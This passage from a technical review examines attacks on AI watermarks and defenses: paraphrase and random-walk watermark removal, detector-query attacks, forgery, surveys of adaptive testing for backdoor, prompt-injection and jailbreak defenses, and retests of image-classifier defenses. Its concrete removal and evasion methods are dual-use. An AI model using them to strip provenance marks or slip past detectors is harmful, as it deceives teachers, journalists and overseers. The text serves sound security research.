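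They also tested SynthID, using paraphrasers they had tuned against two other watermarks. No other method they tried, including paraphrasing with GPT-4o, offered a better combination of evasion and quality. The test used an open toolkit's version of SynthID on texts of up to 256 tokens, so it doesn't measure how Google's or Anthropic's detectors perform with their own settings. It also doesn't show how much better an attacker could do by tuning against SynthID directly.

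### An attack that needs no knowledge of the watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that for any watermark, even one that defeats these paraphrasers, some attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. They point out that the attacker has to preserve the quality of the marked text but not its meaning. For example, a student who wants to hand in an AI-written essay needs an unmarked essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points.

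Their attacker starts with the marked text and repeats three steps:

1. Make a small random change, for instance by having a weak open model replace a few words.
2. Ask a quality judge whether the new version answers the prompt at least as well as the original did.
3. Keep the change if it does, and otherwise undo it.

This process is a random walk among good answers. The proof assumes that the attacker has a reliable quality judge, that small changes have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of them can lead from one good answer to any other. A long enough walk then ends at a text almost independent of where it started. Neither the judge nor the random changes depend on the secret key, so the final text is almost independent of the key too. The detector therefore flags it only about as often as it mistakenly flags unmarked text.

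In the simpler version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the detector's false positive rate. That is 45% when ε is 10%. The probability is halved because this version assumes the walk works only from answers of at least median quality. If the walk works from nearly all answers, the probability rises to almost 1 − ε.

This attacker is oblivious, because it never uses the detector and doesn't need to know which watermark it is removing. The argument therefore covers watermarks that nobody has invented yet. It also means that an attack can be strong without adapting to the defense, if the attacker is patient and has a good way to judge quality.

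The assumption about the walk is the easiest to question. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs many good answers to choose from. If a math problem has only one correct solution in a fixed format, the attacker can't vary the answer, but the developer can't watermark it either. This shows that many good answers must exist, but not that small changes connect them or that an attacker could get from one to another in a practical number of steps. In the theorem, the number of steps grows with the time the walk takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, and that time could be long.

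The attack took a manageable number of steps in their experiments. They had Llama 2 7B continue news stories for 200 tokens and attacked three text watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant designed to resist edits, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. They chose the number of steps to push the average below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector flags 5% of unmarked texts by mistake. GPT-4 rated the original texts slightly higher, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but these averages cover only texts on which the attack succeeded.

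The quality judge was essential. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text to all 40 continuations that the weak model used for the changes wrote by itself. The attacker could therefore get unmarked text that was better than its own model could write alone. A version of the attack also worked on two image watermarks, though it used an image model not much weaker than the ones it attacked.

### Users who learn from earlier answers

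*Watermarks in the Sand* rules out strong watermarks, its term for those that resist any efficient attack that preserves quality. It does not rule out weak ones, which resist only a stated set of changes. Guarantees for weak watermarks are limited in the same way as the classifier certificates described earlier, because an attacker can always make a change outside the set.

A watermark's guarantee can depend on the attacker being oblivious, meaning that their prompts don't depend on the model's earlier answers. Earlier proofs covered a single text generated from a single prompt, but ordinary users send several prompts and base later ones on earlier answers. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives an example where this matters. Suppose a model watermarks every answer unless the prompt already contains its watermark. Someone who sends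 only one prompt always gets marked text, because they can't write a marked prompt without the key. But if they paste that answer into a second prompt, the model returns unmarked text, and they don't have to edit anything.

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn suggested this example after finding a mistake in an earlier version of the paper. That version claimed that, for certain watermarks, robustness against oblivious users implied robustness against adaptive ones.

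Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach proved that one existing watermark resists adaptive users. The attacker has neither the key nor access to the detector, but can send many prompts, choose each one after reading the earlier answers, and combine pieces of the answers into a new text. The detector will still find the watermark if the new text contains at least one "block" from an answer, which is a passage where the model had enough freedom to choose its words. The proof requires the block to be an exact copy, so it doesn't cover someone who paraphrases everything.

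They also show how to trace a text to the account that produced it. The model marks each block with one randomly chosen digit of the user's binary ID, so a text needs enough blocks to reveal every digit. For a service with 180 million users, an ID takes 28 binary digits, and with about 290 blocks the chance that a digit is missing is below 0.1%. If several users combine their answers, a longer ID lets the method identify at least one of them and almost never accuse anyone else.

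*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) proved guarantees that hold under much heavier editing. A generative model uses random numbers to choose words or start an image. The paper's method replaces these numbers with a codeword that looks random to anyone without the key. The detector works backward from the finished text or image to estimate the numbers, then checks whether they are close to a codeword.

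In one construction, the detector still recognizes a codeword after an attacker changes any digits they choose, as long as they change fewer than half. This holds even if the attacker has studied many codewords or has the key that creates them. No code could do better, because changing half of the digits at random destroys all the information. In another construction, the attacker can also query the decoder, choosing each query after seeing the previous answers. That guarantee covers changes to fewer than a quarter of the digits, and it depends on the assumption that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem, is hard to solve.

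Both guarantees cover replaced digits but not inserted or deleted ones. They suit images better than text, because an image corresponds to a fixed-length list of numbers, while adding one word to a text shifts every word after it. The detector's errors in estimating the original numbers also count toward the limit.

### Attackers who can query the detector

Limiting how many digits change does not limit how much an image changes. Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts an image from 16,384 random numbers, and a watermark based on these codes uses the codeword to set their signs. Many of the numbers are close to zero, so a tiny change can reverse their signs. Reversing a quarter of the signs with random noise takes noise as large as the original list of numbers. If the attacker changes only the numbers nearest to zero, a change about 9% as large is enough.

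An earlier defense tried to prevent this by applying a secret rotation that mixes all the numbers. An attacker who doesn't know the rotation can't tell which changes will reverse signs. The defense's designers proved that no efficient attacker could do better than adding random noise, even after collecting many marked images. But they assumed the attacker had no access to the detector.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) removes that assumption and breaks the defense. The attacker sends the detector a batch of queries and works out the rotation from the answers. The defense uses the same rotation for every image, so the attacker needs to do this only once. The rotation, like the fixed open door in the ten-door example, is an unchanging secret that the system's responses reveal.

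Lee and Chang's replacement uses a fresh transformation for each image and hides the information needed to reconstruct that transformation. They prove that an efficient attacker can do at best about as well as someone who adds random noise √2 times as large. The attacker may query the detector but must choose all the queries before seeing any answers or receiving the image to attack. Lee and Chang defend this limit by arguing that companies restrict how many queries each account can make. An attacker can spread a fixed list of queries over many accounts, whereas one who waits for each answer has to send them one at a time. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who has enough time to do this.

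The theorems therefore allow quite different attackers:

| Result | What the attacker can use | What the theorem says |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach | Many prompts, each chosen after earlier answers; no detector | The mark survives if one block remains intact |
| Alrabiah and colleagues, first construction | Many codewords, or the key that creates them; no detector | The mark survives if less than half of the digits change |
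| Alrabiah and colleagues, second construction | Many codewords, and detector queries chosen after earlier answers | The mark survives if less than a quarter of the digits change |
| Secret rotation | Many marked images; no detector | Removal works no better than random noise |
| Lee and Chang | Many marked images and one batch of detector queries | Removal works no better than random noise √2 times as large |
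| *Watermarks in the Sand* | A quality judge and a source of small changes; no key or detector | The attacker can remove any watermark |

Whether outsiders can query a detector is partly a business decision. Lee and Chang note that the public can already use Google's SynthID detector, that a popular open-source program approximates it, and that Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text watermark. Stellman (2026) writes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test text for Claude's mark in November 2026. Companies have a security reason to keep detectors private, but doing so prevents teachers and journalists from using them.

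### Forgery

Some attackers want a detector to flag something that the model didn't write, perhaps to discredit a genuine document or embarrass the company behind the model. Robustness can make this easier, because if a mark survives light editing, someone can reverse a marked text's meaning by adding the word "not" and still keep the mark. Alrabiah and colleagues cite practical attacks that use access to a model and its detector to forge watermarks as well as remove them. A mark can also be misleading without any bad intent. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, reports that Claude's mark can appear in human writing that Claude has edited. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) combines digital signatures with pseudorandom codes like those of Alrabiah and colleagues to prevent forgery. A developer would have to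 decide how much editing such a watermark should tolerate, since a forger can make the same edits.

### What a removable watermark is good for

Defenders of watermarking reply that it can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues themselves suggest that weak watermarks could help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data, trace exact copies to their source, and make cheating or misinformation less convenient. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach add that a little extra work can make a bad actor's job much harder.

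The experiments suggest that removing a watermark from text takes little extra work. Diaa and colleagues spent less than $10 on tuning and published their paraphrasers, so later attackers don't have to pay for tuning. Someone who asks another chatbot to rewrite a passage may remove the mark without knowing it was there. Rewriting with ChatGPT 3.5 removed it 86.1% of the time. The watermark is much easier to detect when people copy text directly or change only a few words. Its usefulness depends on how many people do that, and there is separate evidence that many attackers make little effort.

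Developers could also try to keep the watermarking method secret. Lukas and colleagues accept that this stops attackers from tuning against the method until it leaks. But paraphrasers tuned against one text watermark worked nearly as well on others, so secrecy may protect text watermarks less than it appears to.

With a threshold of 4, a positive result on the green list test is strong evidence that the key was used in generating the text, unless someone forged the mark. A negative result is less conclusive, because a person may have written the text, the passage may have been too short, it may have come from a model without the watermark, or someone may have paraphrased it.

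## How often published work tests an adaptive attacker

Few researchers have counted how often published tests of AI defenses let the attacker adapt to the defense. The most complete count covers defenses against backdoors. For most other defenses, including those that protect language models, the evidence is statements from researchers who know the field.

### Backdoor defenses

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square, called the trigger, onto some of the stop signs in a set of training photographs and relabel them as speed limit signs. The trained model mistakes stop signs with the yellow square for speed limit signs, but it still recognizes ordinary stop signs, so a normal accuracy test doesn't detect the backdoor. A "clean-label" attack is harder to notice because the attacker adds triggers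 but leaves the labels correct.

Some defenses search the training data for suspicious examples, and others change the training process or inspect the finished model. An oblivious attacker uses a standard trigger, while an adaptive attacker finds out what the defense looks for and designs a trigger that avoids it.

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers that proposed backdoor defenses between 2018 and 2025. All but two appeared at nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI. They added the other two because later papers often use them for comparison. For each paper, they recorded details such as the datasets and attacks used and whether it tested an adaptive attacker, meaning one who responds to the defense. About 58% of the papers considered one (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), which leaves about 77 papers that did not.

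The gap between the two kinds of conference may be due to chance. The sample has 133 papers from AI conferences and 48 from security conferences. If authors at both were equally likely to consider an adaptive attacker, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time.

If the gap is real, it may reflect what each community is used to reading. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security. Among these, security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for every defense paper, compared with 1.1 for AI venues. Reviewers who mostly read attack papers may be quicker to ask how an attacker would respond to a new defense, but Zhang did not count tests against adaptive attackers.

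Backdoor researchers also use old attacks. According to Abad and colleagues, most papers tested between one and five attacks. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. If a 2025 paper tested its defense against only those five, every attack it used was at least four years old.

### "Almost never" or 58%

In the introduction to the same review, Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers who know how the defense works, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure.

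The two statements may use different definitions. Abad and colleagues say they recorded whether each paper tested an adaptive attacker, but they report that 58% "consider" one. The 58% might include papers that discuss such an attacker without running an experiment. It might also include papers that use a published attack designed to evade earlier defenses, although that attacker knows nothing about the new one. The introduction specifies an attacker who is aware of the defense, which would exclude both kinds of paper.

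The introduction could also be loosely worded. For example, it says that the team retested 15 defenses, while the abstract and the paper's own list both give 16. The 58% is better evidence than "almost never" because it comes from going through the papers one by one. Abad and colleagues say they have released their spreadsheet, so other researchers could check what counted as considering an adaptive attacker.

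The figure covers only leading conferences. Abad and colleagues note that there are many more backdoor-defense papers elsewhere, and their evaluations may differ.

### An earlier count in computer security

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences. Most of these papers used machine learning as a security tool, such as for detecting malware or network intrusions. The review checked each paper for ten common mistakes, including an "inappropriate threat model," meaning a failure to consider attacks on the machine learning itself.

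They used six reviewers, all of whom had published on machine learning and security at these conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third who could settle disagreements. They marked each mistake as present, partly present, not present or unclear from the text, and gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. They revised their criteria twice, and each time rechecked the papers they had already reviewed. Before they settled their disagreements, their agreement score was 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

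Arp and colleagues found an inappropriate threat model at least partly present in more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed. This share doesn't measure how many papers lacked adaptive tests, because a paper could avoid the mistake by narrowing its claims, and one that ignored attacks on its model altogether had a more basic problem than testing against a weak attacker. The papers were chosen to represent a range of topics, so the share may not hold for security research in general. Still, the result shows that the problem was common at leading conferences before most work on language-model defenses began.

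### What reviewers of language-model research have counted

No comparable count appears to exist for defenses of language models, although several teams have reviewed large numbers of papers.

*A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) is the review closest to this subject and covers 88 studies. For each defense, its catalog lists the reported results, the language models and attack data behind them, whether the code is open, and whether the defense works with any model. It does not list whether the attacker adapted to the defense. Readers can't tell from a dataset's name, because researchers can run its prompts unchanged or use them as the starting point in a search for prompts that get past the defense.

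Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, worked on a much larger scale. They used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers from 2023 to 2026, then sorted the attacks into a grid with four kinds of target and six kinds of technique. People checked 200 of the classifications and found 92% correct. The team found that three widely used benchmarks together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. One covers four cells, all for attacks that get past a model's safety training, and the other two cover the same two cells, for prompt injections against agents.

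This is useful evidence about static attack sets. A developer could report low attack success rates on all three benchmarks without testing three quarters of the attack types in the grid. But even a benchmark that covered all 24 cells would still be a fixed list and wouldn't test adaptation. A defense that passes it might still fail against an attacker who adapts within a single cell.

Iyer and colleagues also found that 376 of the papers mention GCG, the automated search for jailbreak strings described earlier. A paper can mention GCG without testing against it, and even a test with GCG may not be adaptive, because researchers can run the method without changing it to suit the defense.

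*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) used a review method much like that of Arp and colleagues. Its team of 15 researchers reviewed all 72 papers centered on language models at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers per paper. About half of the papers studied the security of language models themselves, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding software bugs. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls. The team listed only problems that language models create or make worse, such as test questions leaking into training data and vague descriptions of which model was used, and none of the nine pitfalls is about adaptive attackers.

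*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by which part of an agent they concern and how long an attack takes to unfold. Only 18 of the papers are about defenses, so counting the adaptive tests among them would give a rough idea of how common such tests are in the field.

### What researchers say instead

There are judgments of how often published work tests an adaptive attacker, but no count. Nasr and colleagues write that researchers no longer test most jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses against strong adaptive attacks. Instead, they say, researchers reuse fixed sets of prompts from earlier work or run general-purpose attacks such as GCG with little compute and without adjusting them to the defense. They cite eight works that reuse prompts, but do not say how many papers they looked at or what share used strong adaptive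 attacks.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point to three prompt injection detectors whose designers largely ignored adaptive attacks. They also point to several other defenses whose designers tested them mainly with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. They picked these examples to make an argument, so the examples can't show how common the problem is.

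*AutoDojo* (2026) says that researchers test most prompt-injection defenses for AI agents against the fixed, hand-written attacks that come with a benchmark. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) says something similar about red-team tests of defenses.

These judgments deserve some weight because they agree and come from people who know the papers well. But each comes from a paper that offers a stronger attack or a better test, so its authors have a reason to describe existing tests as weak. Some of the judgments also rely on the same few earlier papers.

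The abstract of *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) overstates how rare adaptive testing is, as the backdoor review does with "almost never." The paper discusses defenses that place fixed rules outside the model to control what an agent may do. The abstract says that researchers have validated every one of these defenses only on static benchmarks. Yet its next sentence mentions an adaptive test that the designers of one defense, Progent, had already run, and the body of the paper says that adaptive testing "has begun in places."

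### Other areas

Researchers who study images altered to fool models have the strongest tradition of adaptive testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues called adaptive attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluating defenses against such images.

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server while keeping their data private. A malicious participant can send updates that damage the model or plant a backdoor. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, examined defenses that filter out suspicious updates and report that researchers had tested most of them against adaptive attackers. However, they add that papers define adaptive attackers so differently that the results are hard to compare.

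*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defenses for federated learning and found that 40% used simplistic attacks. That doesn't contradict Krauß and Dmitrienko, because whether an attack adapts to the defense doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is. The adaptive attack on layered defenses in *TriShieldRAG*, for instance, required only leaving out one formatting choice.

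Privacy defenses try to stop attackers from learning whose data a model was trained on. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that "a number" of evaluations used weak or non-adaptive attacks. They retested five defenses and measured about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had, partly because they adapted the attack to each defense and partly because they focused on the most vulnerable records instead of averaging over all of them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes adaptive testing as "limited" for related defenses that try to stop attackers from reconstructing training images from a model.

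There is less evidence on watermarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states that earlier studies had not considered adaptive attacks, but it concerns watermarks that prove who owns a model. *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* (2024) lists the usual test attacks on watermarks in generated text and images, including small edits and regeneration with another model, but does not count how many researchers adapt them.

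Control evaluations assume that the AI model itself may work against its safeguards. The table marks them as unknown because there is no known count of how many published control evaluations include an adaptive attacker.

| Area | Basis | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor defenses | Counted | About 58% of 183 papers considered an adaptive attacker (Abad and colleagues) |
| Machine learning for security tasks | Counted, but for a broader problem | More than half of 30 papers had at least a partly unsuitable threat model (Arp and colleagues) |
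| Federated learning | Judged | Most filtering defenses faced an adaptive attacker, but definitions differed (Krauß and Dmitrienko) |
| Defenses against altered images | Judged | Adaptive tests were standard by 2020 (Tramèr and colleagues) |
| Certified robustness | Unknown | No known count; a valid proof covers adaptive attackers, but only within its stated set |
| Privacy defenses | Judged | Weak or non-adaptive attacks persisted in a number of evaluations (Aerni and colleagues) |
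| Watermarks that prove model ownership | Judged | Studies before 2021 had not considered adaptive attacks (*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*) |
| Watermarks in generated text and images | Unknown | No known count |
| Jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses | Judged | Most lacked strong adaptive tests (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Prompt-injection defenses for agents | Judged | Most faced only fixed attacks (*AutoDojo*) |
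| Red-team tests of defenses | Judged | Most used fixed lists (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*) |
| Control evaluations | Unknown | No known count |

### Adaptive tests that are too weak

A yes-or-no count treats an adaptive test that took an afternoon the same as one that took months. *TriShieldRAG* calls its attack "adaptive but minimal" and lists several stronger kinds that it did not try. Abad and colleagues caution that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defense works. The share of backdoor papers with a strong adaptive test could therefore be well below 58%. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests.

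A test that varies an attack's settings can still miss a combination that succeeds. The original evaluation of NegLS, a defense against the reconstruction of training images, varied the attack's objective, learning rate and starting points. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that the evaluation never combined a higher learning rate with one particular objective, and that this combination revealed a weakness. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings. An attack with five settings and four options for each has 1,024 versions, but starting from one version and changing one setting at a time covers only 16 of them.

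An adaptive attack can also fail for technical reasons that have little to do with the defense. In federated learning, attackers want the backdoor to work, but they also want their update to look normal on whatever the server measures. The usual method combines these goals into one score for training to minimize:

Loss = α × (backdoor and accuracy loss) + (1 − α) × (detection loss)

If the server measures two things, the detection loss has two parts. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's example, one part equals 1 and the other equals 0.0001. Training then mostly reduces the larger part and barely changes the smaller one, so the server can still catch the update on the measure that the smaller part represents. The defense appears to have beaten an adaptive attacker, but the attacker failed because its loss was badly scaled. Krauß and Dmitrienko rescaled the parts to count equally and gave the attacker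 some further freedom to alter the update. The resulting attack got past all nine existing defenses they tested.

An adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the attack it is meant to improve on. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers ran three automated attacks against eight defenses, with and without adapting the attacks to the defense. The adapted version did worse in 8 of the 24 cases. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the unadapted attack, so the best adaptive attacker would never do worse. Chance may explain some of the eight cases, but in the others the search failed to find an attack that the researchers already had. Testing only the adapted versions would have made the defenses in those cases look stronger than they were.

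## Image-classifier defenses retested, 2017 to 2022

Researchers learned mainly from work on image classifiers that they should ask for adaptive tests and that such tests easily go wrong. Between 2017 and 2022, four teams retested 41 published defenses with attacks designed for each one. Only two defenses did about as well as their designers had reported, and both trained the classifier on attacks.

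### Adversarial examples and gradients

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In most tests, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount, often 8 of 255 brightness levels, a change people rarely notice. Researchers report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly.

White-box attackers usually find adversarial images by using the gradient, a list of slopes showing how a tiny change to each pixel value would affect the classifier's error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), and a single calculation gives the slopes for all of them. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, raising every value with a positive slope and lowering every value with a negative one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps,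 recalculates the gradient after each, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, several teams had stopped trying to label altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, using three kinds of attacker. The first was oblivious and did not know that the classifier had a detector. The second knew the detector and all its parameters. The third knew how the designers had trained the detector, but had to train a substitute on different data.

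Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against the oblivious attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. One detector caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and only at a setting that also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

Other detectors worked against an oblivious attacker but failed against an informed one. One network, trained to put adversarial images in a separate class, caught 98.5% of the oblivious attacker's altered images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. An attacker who targeted the defended network directly succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than an undefended network required. The attacker with a substitute network succeeded 98% of the time.

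One detector worked because of a quirk in the MNIST dataset. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always blank, and the detector picked up the slight changes that standard attacks made to them. It missed changes that left those pixels alone. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and altered images.

None of the ten detectors withstood the informed attacker. The best one ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected images whose results varied too much. The attacker had to make changes about five times larger to evade it on CIFAR-10, but they were still too small to see.

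### Gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They included every accepted defense that was claimed, but not proven, to withstand white-box attackers, so they could not have picked easy targets.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking, meaning that their gradients no longer led an attacker to adversarial examples, even though those examples still existed. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail for reasons that have little to do with the classifier's robustness. Athalye and colleagues fully bypassed the masking in six defenses, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly bypassed it in the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy.

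Masking is often visible in the designers' own results, where a weaker attack succeeds more often than a stronger one. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with training on attacks, it was 80% accurate against a white-box attacker but only 67% accurate against images that the designers had made for a different classifier. A white-box attacker could have used those same images, so its true accuracy against such an attacker was at most 67%.

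Another sign of a flawed evaluation is a reported accuracy higher than any classifier could achieve under the attack. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full brightness range. Such an attacker can turn any image into a uniform gray square. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that sees only gray squares can be right about 10% of the time.

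### Building an adaptive attack

An attacker first works out what the defense relies on, which can make the attack much simpler than the defense. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues retested combined three neural networks and four scores for each label. They found that only one of the scores varied enough between labels to matter, and an attack on that score alone cut accuracy to below 5%.

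The attacker then needs a usable gradient. Suppose a defense rounds each brightness level to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Levels of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the slope is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Over larger changes, though, the rounded value rises with the original, so the attacker can keep the rounding when running the classifier but leave it out when calculating slopes. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The slopes are slightly wrong, but they point in a useful direction often enough for the attack to work over many steps. For thermometer encoding, the attackers replaced each jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp.

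If a defense makes random choices, a gradient calculated for one choice may not help with the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradients from several random choices at every step. One defense resized each image at random and then added a border of random width, which gave 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers tested it with an attack that averaged over a small fixed group of combinations, and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible." Athalye and colleagues sampled from the full range of combinations during the attack, and accuracy fell to zero. An attacker doesn't need to try all 12,528, because a sample is enough to estimate the average.

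If the defense includes a detector, the attacker also has to change the objective. Carlini and Wagner searched for the altered image that minimized

(size of the change)² + c × (classifier penalty + detector penalty)

The classifier penalty falls to zero once the image gets the label the attacker wants, and the detector penalty falls to zero once the detector accepts the image. The constant c weights these goals against keeping the change small. The formula can be hard to minimize. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the detector that switched off random parts left 60% of the images detected because its objective was badly scaled, much as in the earlier federated-learning example. An attack with an objective that was easier to minimize succeeded 98% of the time.

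### Scoring each image separately

Papers often test several attacks and report the accuracy under each. Even the lowest of these figures can overstate the classifier's robustness. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 50 of a set of 100, and another fools it on images 51 to 100. Accuracy is 50% under either attack. An attacker who picks the attack that works on each image fools the classifier on all 100, so accuracy is 0%.

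Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as correctly labeled only if it survives every attack. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can run the attacks in private and submit only the image that works, so this standard doesn't give the attacker extra tries at the real system.

Combining two attacks lowers measured accuracy more when they fool different images. If each fools 50 of 100 images, accuracy under the combination is 50% when they fool the same images and about 25% when their successes are independent. In one test in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), accuracy was 65.9% under one attack, 61.1% under another, and 61.0% when an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under both. The weaker attack fooled almost no images that the stronger one missed. Adding more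 attacks of the same type to a test may therefore do little to improve it.

### Thirteen defenses from 2018 to 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no new defenses came with an adaptive test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet when they retested thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, they got past every one.

They describe almost all of the thirteen papers as including an adaptive test, though their own case studies say that three had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. For six of the defenses, the accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the retest is easy to compare:

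| Defense | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Network that keeps only its strongest signals, trained on attacks | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks combined through error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| Averaging over random mixtures with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deleting and reconstructing random pixels, trained on attacks | about 50% | 32% |
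| A separate detector for each label | 55% | 37% |

The attacker could change each pixel value by about 8 brightness levels, or about 2.5 for the networks trained to disagree.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. But they fixed the list before attacking and reported every case. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

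The retests needed no new techniques. The designers had mostly used suitable tools incorrectly, and often in more complicated ways than necessary. For the networks trained to disagree, the main problem was that the designers' attack stopped too early, after ten steps of PGD. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of each step, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. Starting each attack from three different random points brought it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack brought it to zero.

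One defense blended each incoming image with randomly chosen others and averaged the classifier's outputs. The designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting changes to the image, but averaging several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same classifier without mixing, so the mixing had contributed almost nothing. In the original results, the designers' adaptive attack did little better than their oblivious one, which was a hint of this problem.

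In another case, the designers' own attack optimized the wrong objective. The defense had a detector for each label. In one version, an ordinary classifier chose a label, and that label's detector then accepted or rejected the image. An attacker had to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier gave the altered image, but the designers' attack could also optimize against the others. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn and kept the best result for each image. This cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. They doubted that anyone could reduce it much further, since doubling the number of steps and starting from ten random points lowered it by only one more percentage point.

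One defense tried to detect attacks by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the classifier's scores shifted in an unusual way. It relied on a pattern in existing attacks, which tend to produce images that the classifier is either barely fooled by or far too confident about. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image with a different label. Once they also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell from a reported 71% to zero, which left the detector more likely to reject a natural image than an attack.

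Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defenses. The reported result of an adaptive test may therefore reflect the tester's effort and skill more than the strength of the defense.

### Defenses that adjust themselves

Croce and colleagues retested nine defenses that adapt to each image as it arrives. Some correct the image in a series of small steps, and others adjust values inside the classifier. The word "adaptive" in the paper's title describes these defenses, not the attacker.

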